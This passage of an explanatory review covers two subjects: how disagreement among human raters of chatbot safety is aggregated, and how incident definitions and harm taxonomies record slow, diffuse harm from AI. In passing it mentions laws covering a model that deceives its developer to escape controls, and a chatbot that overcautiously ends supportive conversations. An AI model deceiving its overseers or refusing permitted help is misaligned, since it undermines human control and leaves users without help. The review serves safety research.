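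An overall agreement score doesn't reveal the split either. Two randomly chosen raters agree about this reply 62% of the time, the same as if every rater had a 26% chance of flagging it. Within each group, raters agree 82% of the time, but an analyst can calculate this only with a record of each rater's group.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) look for separate peaks in the ratings instead. Suppose 40% of raters give a comment 1 out of 5, 30% give it 5, and 10% choose each score in between. The second peak is 20 percentage points higher than the score next to it. Dividing this by the height of the main peak, 40, gives a polarisation of 0.5. If the ratings had only one peak, the polarisation would be zero.

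Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that linking polarisation to particular groups takes at most about 20 raters per comment. Pooling many comments doesn't make up for having few raters on each, because if women are stricter than men about one comment and more lenient about another, the differences can cancel out.

Most DICES conversations showed little polarisation on the question about unfair bias. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest this is because the chatbot had already learned to avoid unsafe speech. The 80/20 example therefore shows what a majority vote can hide, but not how often this happens. Oesterling and colleagues did find rules, for most demographic groups in DICES, that covered conversations the group flagged but the overall majority called safe.

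### Estimating each rater's reliability

Developers can use the same votes in several ways, each with its own assumption:

| Method | Result for the reply in the example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each rater's reliability | Safe | There is one true answer, which raters sometimes miss |
| Train on the spread of votes | 26% unsafe | The pool has the right mix of raters |
| Model each group | 10% unsafe for one group, 90% for the other | Differences follow the recorded groups and carry over to new replies |
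| Rewrite the rule | Depends on the new wording | Raters disagree because the rule is unclear |

Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method for estimating raters' reliability in 1979. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) summarises the method, which infers each rater's error rates by maximum likelihood. The calculation can start by provisionally accepting the majority vote on each reply. It then estimates how often each rater flags harmful and safe replies, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is harmful, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. If a rater flags 80% of harmful replies and 10% of safe ones, a flag from that rater multiplies the odds that the reply is harmful by eight.

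The Dawid–Skene method can help when a true answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with simulated votes on each product's category. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher (on a 100-point scale) when trained on Dawid–Skene labels instead of majority-vote labels.

If the dispute is about values, a minority's judgments can have no effect on the method's result. Suppose the smaller group flags 90% of the replies that the majority calls safe and 90% of those that the majority calls harmful. A flag from this group then leaves the estimated odds of harm unchanged. Tests that flip labels at random, such as those in TraCeS, would not reveal this problem, because they do not simulate a group with a consistently different standard.

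### Training on the spread of votes

Instead of choosing a winner, a developer can train a model to predict the share of raters who flag each reply. If q is the model's estimate for the reply in the example, the training loss is:

−0.26 log q − 0.74 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q is 26%. Training on the majority label would instead push q towards zero, which *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) describes as forcing the model into false confidence. A training system that accepts only yes-or-no labels can still use the spread of votes by drawing one rater's vote at random each time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that this gives the same training objective, on average, as using the full spread.

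*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) measured how training on the spread of human answers affects accuracy on ambiguous images. Accuracy rose by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, on top of any gain from correcting the original labels. A prediction counted as accurate if it matched the most common human answer, so the minority votes helped the model predict the majority answer. The result doesn't show that the model represented the minority better.

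The spread also depends on the mix of raters. If the two groups in the example were the same size, 50% of raters would flag the reply instead of 26%. The spread doesn't show whether two groups hold opposite views or everyone is unsure.

### Modelling groups and individuals

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, trained a network to predict individual ratings. The network chooses between several specialised parts using the text and the rater's identity and demographic details. It outperformed the alternatives for every demographic group on a large set of ratings of toxic comments, but a language model without this structure did better on DICES. Raters in DICES disagreed a lot (alpha of 0.24), but their demographic details predicted little of the disagreement.

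In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link between raters' traits and their ratings. They chose 150 requests to a chatbot, favouring ones likely to divide opinion, and had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the requests from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis also included combinations of traits.

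A person's own ratings predicted their other ratings better than the group's average ratings did. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of another 50. Even with 100 examples, its average error was 19.6 points. When the examples were the group's average ratings, the error was 25.4 points, only slightly better than the 26.3 with no examples.

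### Rewriting the rule

A developer can use disagreement to find unclear rules. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), three senior content reviewers assessed individual policy rules. They agreed less on categories where the verdict depends on intent or context, which suggests that those categories would benefit most from more guidance.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used disagreement between language models in a similar way. Where the models' responses differed widely, OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to frequently break the company's own specification. In some of these cases, the specification's principles conflicted. The three language models judging compliance agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the wording differently.

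The wording of a question can also change what raters report. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images and analysed 5,372 of their comments. Raters consistently expected the images to be more harmful to others than to themselves, so a question that doesn't specify who might be harmed leaves each rater to decide whom to consider. Raters also objected to distorted faces and other faults that didn't fit the study's categories of bias, sexual content and violence.

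Oesterling and colleagues did not test whether rewriting rules in response to such findings improves agreement, and they leave that to future work. The psychiatrists' agreement was poor even with a detailed rubric, which suggests that clearer wording may not be enough when people have different priorities.

### Making one decision from many votes

A chatbot must either send a reply or withhold it, so a developer who keeps the disagreement still needs a decision rule. Suppose sending a harmful reply is c times as bad as withholding a harmless one. If the developer treats the share of raters who flag a reply as the probability that it is harmful, the chatbot should withhold the reply when that share exceeds 1/(1 + c). A majority vote is the case where both mistakes are equally bad (c = 1). If c is 4, the threshold is 20% and the chatbot withholds the reply in the example.

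But the share of raters who object isn't necessarily the probability of harm. In the example, it hides the fact that almost everyone in the smaller group considers the reply harmful. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. This would protect the smaller group, but it could only make the policy stricter. If ten groups each objected to a different 5% of replies, the chatbot would withhold half of them. Withholding help can also do harm. According to the psychiatrist study, an overcautious chatbot could end a supportive conversation with someone who has little access to professional care.

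A developer could instead apply each user's own standard. This might work for crude jokes, but not for a request that endangers other people or for a user whose delusion the chatbot is confirming. The psychiatrist study suggests choosing raters whose approach suits a known setting, such as a crisis line. But the developer of a general chatbot can't know in advance whether the next user will be in crisis.

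The study also recommends more cautious behaviour or human review where experts disagree strongly. Review gives difficult cases more attention, but the reviewer also has a point of view. A written decision rule would at least make reviewers' decisions more consistent.

Developers who need a single decision have a good reason to choose such a rule, but they don't need to discard the individual votes before training. Keeping the votes lets them calculate a majority at any time and preserves information that they can't recover from a majority label. However, they should correct or remove votes that come from misunderstanding the task, so that the model doesn't learn a mistake as a point of view.

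Capturing disagreement in useful detail costs more, because 20 raters per reply cost four times as much as five. A developer could save money by starting with three raters and adding more only when they disagree. But about 41% of the time, all three would call the reply in the example safe, so the developer would not add any more raters.

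## How harm taxonomies and incident records treat slow harm

Raters can judge a chatbot's reply before anyone acts on it. Once the chatbot is in use, much of the evidence about what went wrong comes from incident records, which collect reports of harm involving AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that audits before release may not prevent every incident, partly because new abilities can appear after release. Researchers also use the records as data. For example, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) used 499 incidents to study which harms generative AI causes and who suffers them.

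Each entry in an incident record is a failure label for a deployed system, so the definition of an incident determines which harms anyone can learn from. A harm outside the definition gets no entry, and an analyst who counts entries treats it as zero, just as a safety critic does with an unlabelled failure.

### What each scheme counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines AI incidents in a way that can include slow harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They explain that this wording allows for smaller incidents that accumulate into a serious one. The word "circumstance" also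 allows for harm without a distinct event, since a circumstance can last a year. The OECD calls an event a hazard if harm is plausible but has not occurred, including near misses.

The AIAAIC repository, an independent collection of AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident much more narrowly, as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). This definition excludes gradual harm and harm that nobody reports.

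The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, has two tiers, incidents and issues. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An issue is an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected", so it can include hidden harm. They added the issue tier because reports that did not qualify as incidents were accumulating. At least nine of these reports concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, where no misidentification was yet known.

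The founders of the AI Incident Database deliberately chose a name that refers to events. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of the database's workshop slides, lists the names they considered in 2018 and gives the objection to "hazards" as "Not event-y".

The definitions in law are narrower still, because they trigger duties. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident must directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

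- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not have to be reported under Article 73, which sets a deadline of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. The deception must happen outside a test and materially increase catastrophic risk, but it need not have harmed anyone. The statute limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that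 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The California law has been in force since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

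### One slow harm under every definition

Suppose a million people use an assistant for a year, and each makes 100 important decisions. Without the assistant they would get 20 wrong on average, and with it they get 21. The assistant has caused a million extra bad decisions. But no user can tell which of their mistakes it caused, because chance alone typically moves a person's total by about four in either direction.

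None of the schemes discusses this exact case, so the answers below are inferences from their wording.

| Scheme | Is the case recorded? | When? | As how many incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes, if worse judgement counts as harm to health or communities | Once someone shows that harm occurred | One series of events |
| OECD hazard | Yes, on the same condition | Once harm is plausible | One |
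| AIAAIC | No, because nothing sudden happened | Only if, say, a scandal follows | One, for the scandal |
| AI Incident Database, incident | Probably | Once someone publicly alleges harm | One, possibly with variants |
| AI Incident Database, issue | Yes | While the harm is still undetected | One |
| EU serious incident | Probably not | Only if a bad decision has a serious outcome or the provider breached a rights obligation | Unclear |
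| California critical safety incident | No | Never | None |

Even when a harm fits the definition, somebody has to notice it before it can be recorded. The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents in news reports (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The monitor would pick up a year of slightly worse decisions only after a journalist wrote about them. The OECD plans to let people submit reports directly, which would help if users recognised the harm.

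In practice, the AI Incident Database covers slow harm more readily than its definition suggests. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) say that its editors index harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. They add that such entries are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

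Slow harm is hard to record partly because it is hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Yet the database's standard fields include only one approximate date, according to Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. An analyst who plots incidents by month would see the scandal as a single point.

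Counting incidents is just as awkward, because the scandal could be one incident or thousands, one for each family. McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant" for repeat incidents that have the same causes, cause similar harms and involve the same system. Variants save editors from investigating every repeat, but each one still has to be a recognisable event, so nobody could list the assistant's million bad decisions, even as variants.

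### What the gaps do to research

Li and colleagues warn that harms that accumulate, such as the loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in the two databases they used, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They also chose not to guess whether an incident was an early sign of a slower harm.

This limitation affects one of Li and colleagues' main findings. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, and malicious use contributed to 198. They conclude that policy should prioritize these third parties, but they also note that cumulative harms, such as dependence and isolation, may fall largely on users. Users may therefore appear relatively safe in the records partly because the harms they suffer are slow.

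This bias has a clear direction, but its size is unclear. Other reporting biases also affect the records, since a convincing deepfake makes a better news story than a gradual loss of skill.

### Tangible, intangible and observable harm

Harm taxonomies sort incidents after someone has recorded them. The AI Incident Database uses one built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* requires a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. The database lists this link as one of four required elements, along with an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or harm issue, and an AI system.

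CSET separates tangible harm from intangible harm and requires tangible harm to involve observable injury, loss or damage. Suppose one of the assistant's users loses $500 through a bad decision. The loss is observable, but its link to the assistant is not, because the user might have made the same mistake anyway. The decline in judgement fits better under intangible harm, which does not have to be observable but still needs a direct link to the assistant. The OECD's definition is easier to satisfy because it covers harm caused "directly or indirectly".

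A harm that can't be observed in any individual can still be easy to observe in a group. A year-long trial could randomly give the assistant to 250 people and withhold it from another 250. If everyone started out equally error-prone, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the extra bad decision per person. Evidence of this kind could meet CSET's test, but only if the test's users accept a difference between groups as an observation and a randomised comparison as a direct link.

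A category for intangible harm is also of little use if editors leave it blank. Paeth and colleagues reported that 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET labels in 2024. Krawczyk and colleagues found in 2026 that editors still filled in such labels inconsistently.

Other taxonomies explicitly include time in how they describe harm. The OECD's list of dimensions includes reversibility, timeframe, and whether a harm is a one-off or cumulative. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, name 66 types of harm and treat duration and reversibility as attributes that affect a harm's severity. They report that their categories cover more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents, but this is weak evidence that the categories cover slow harm, because AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden event. They also checked the categories against a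 review of 1,781 documents on social risks, which is not limited to sudden events.

### Problems that remain open

Sidhu and colleagues, whose review appeared at a workshop in July 2026, list open problems at each stage of handling incidents:

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Definition | Whether to agree on one definition and include unrealised harm; how to test whether a definition is useful; when an incident begins and ends; how to count repeats and harm spread over many people |
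| Taxonomy | How to cover every incident without overlapping or vague categories; how to keep categories meaningful as technology changes; whether lists of future risks can classify past incidents |
| Monitoring | Whether to standardise the sorting of alerts; who is responsible when signs are scattered across companies; how to catch more incidents without swamping staff; how to protect privacy |
| Reporting | What reports are for; what should be compulsory; how much to ask for at each stage; how to balance fixed categories with free text |
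| Analysis | How to combine detail with large-scale analysis; how to spot signs of new kinds of failure; which forecasting methods to borrow from other fields |

Incidents are especially hard to count when harm is diffuse. If an assistant worsens the judgement of a million users for a year, a database could record one incident for the whole system, which gives it the same weight as one car running a red light, or one incident per user, which makes it outweigh everything else in the database. Storing the number of people affected and the average loss as separate fields would avoid this choice, because analysts could then weight the entry to suit their question.

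The European Commission's reporting template includes start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them, so the end could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people filing reports mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, which would let them report a slow harm without inventing a precise start date.

A 2025 study by Yan, Chen and colleagues of production incidents in generative AI cloud services found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors therefore miss a lot even where engineers have good measurements of the service. But users notice production incidents, such as outages, because the running service fails. Monitors would probably miss more slow harm, and people might not notice what the monitors missed.

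### Reporting near misses

Fields such as aviation collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Supporters of compulsory reporting for all incidents, including near misses, argue that it would reveal harms that look insignificant one at a time but are severe in total. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend easy reporting channels, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning reports into new tests and interface changes.

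Near-miss reporting would work well for errors that people catch, such as a doctor noticing that an assistant has suggested the wrong dose. It is less reliable when the harm is a decline in users' ability to catch errors. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors a month, and its users catch 300 of them at the start of the year but only 200 at the end. If users report every error they catch, near-miss reports fall by a third while uncaught errors rise from 700 to 800. A manager who saw only the reports would think the assistant had improved.

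### Mining what users write

In October 2026, a team at Google tested a way to find AI harm without relying on filed reports. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it identified 575,000 as being about harm from AI. The model then built a taxonomy from the posts with 12 categories and 47 subcategories, one of which is addiction, dependency and over-reliance.

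The method can pick up changes quickly. Grief over the loss of a familiar chatbot surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible in their data within days. However, these were sudden events. The share of posts about misleading AI capabilities and hype is better evidence for slow harm because it rose steadily over the 18 months, though the rise could reflect growing interest in the subject rather than more harm.

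Two researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. It was right about 35 of the accepted posts, a precision of 70%, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it accepted overall may not describe AI harm. The reported recall of 97% applies only to this sample, which had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. Overall, the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If the one error among the 50 rejected posts is typical, the filter missed about 100,000 harm posts and its recall was closer to 80%, though one error in 50 is too little evidence for a precise figure.

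Reddit users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and the taxonomy leaves out some harms to society, including the concentration of power. For the assistant in the example, the method would find users who feel that they can no longer decide anything alone. It would miss users whose judgement had worsened without their noticing, and these could be nearly all the users affected. Rowe and colleagues present the method as a way to find subjects for closer study, and it suits that purpose.

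### The five-layer framework

Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to look for the conditions that let errors go unnoticed. Their framework has five layers, and they suggest measurements for each.

| Layer | What should hold | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The system represents evidence and uncertainty honestly | How often people accept incorrect recommendations |
| Control | Permissions hold under attack | Unauthorised uses of tools per 1,000 |
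| Temporal | Safety lasts across sessions, stored memories and updates | How often safeguards survive hostile conversations of over 50 turns |
| Organisational | People can still audit, overrule and stop the system | How many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch |
| Ecosystem | The information that people and AI rely on stays varied and traceable | The share of retrieved sources that are synthetic, duplicated or untraceable |

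The assistant in the example belongs mainly in the epistemic layer. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Reliance grows as satisfactory answers accumulate, and severe failures may be too rare to reduce it.

Planted errors are the most useful idea here because the tester knows how many there are. Suppose a hospital plants 200 wrong recommendations each quarter among those an AI assistant gives staff, and staff catch 160 at first but only 136 a year later. Chance would rarely produce a fall that large, so the hospital can detect a decline in judgement before it harms a patient. Near-miss reports could mislead the hospital, because they may fall when staff notice fewer errors, which looks like an improvement. To show that the assistant caused the decline, the hospital would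 also need a comparison with staff who did not use it.

Kasneci and Kasneci call their measurements illustrative, and their perspective piece offers no new data showing that organisations using the framework catch more harm. Planting errors also requires an employer or other organisation that can run the test safely, which most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice don't have.

### Why narrow definitions can be better

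A company can obey a reporting duty only if it can tell when the duty applies, and a regulator can punish a breach only if it can prove that the duty applied. A ten-day deadline for reporting a death is easy to check because a death has a date, but in the assistant example nobody could say when a 15-day deadline began.

Broad reporting duties can also produce more reports than anyone can read. Only a tiny share of conversations have severe disempowerment potential, but a large chatbot has so many conversations that reporting every such case would make the urgent ones hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider scope can burden both reporting companies and the authorities that receive the reports.

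These are good reasons to keep the compulsory tier narrow, but not to make it the only tier. McGregor and colleagues point to US aviation, where operators must always report accidents but can usually choose whether to report lesser incidents. They suggest that a tier that does not presume an incident has occurred could encourage companies, for example by waiving penalties, to disclose an event first and decide later how to classify it.

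A narrow trigger can also cover slow harm. California already requires developers to report certain kinds of deception even if nobody has been hurt. A legislature could require companies to test every quarter how well users catch planted errors, and to report within 15 days if the share caught falls by more than 10 percentage points. The test result would have a date and count as one event, even though the harm behind it has no clear beginning and is spread over a million people. The regulator would have to set the test, because a company that chose its own could plant errors too obvious to miss. Neither the EU nor the California definition contains such a trigger.
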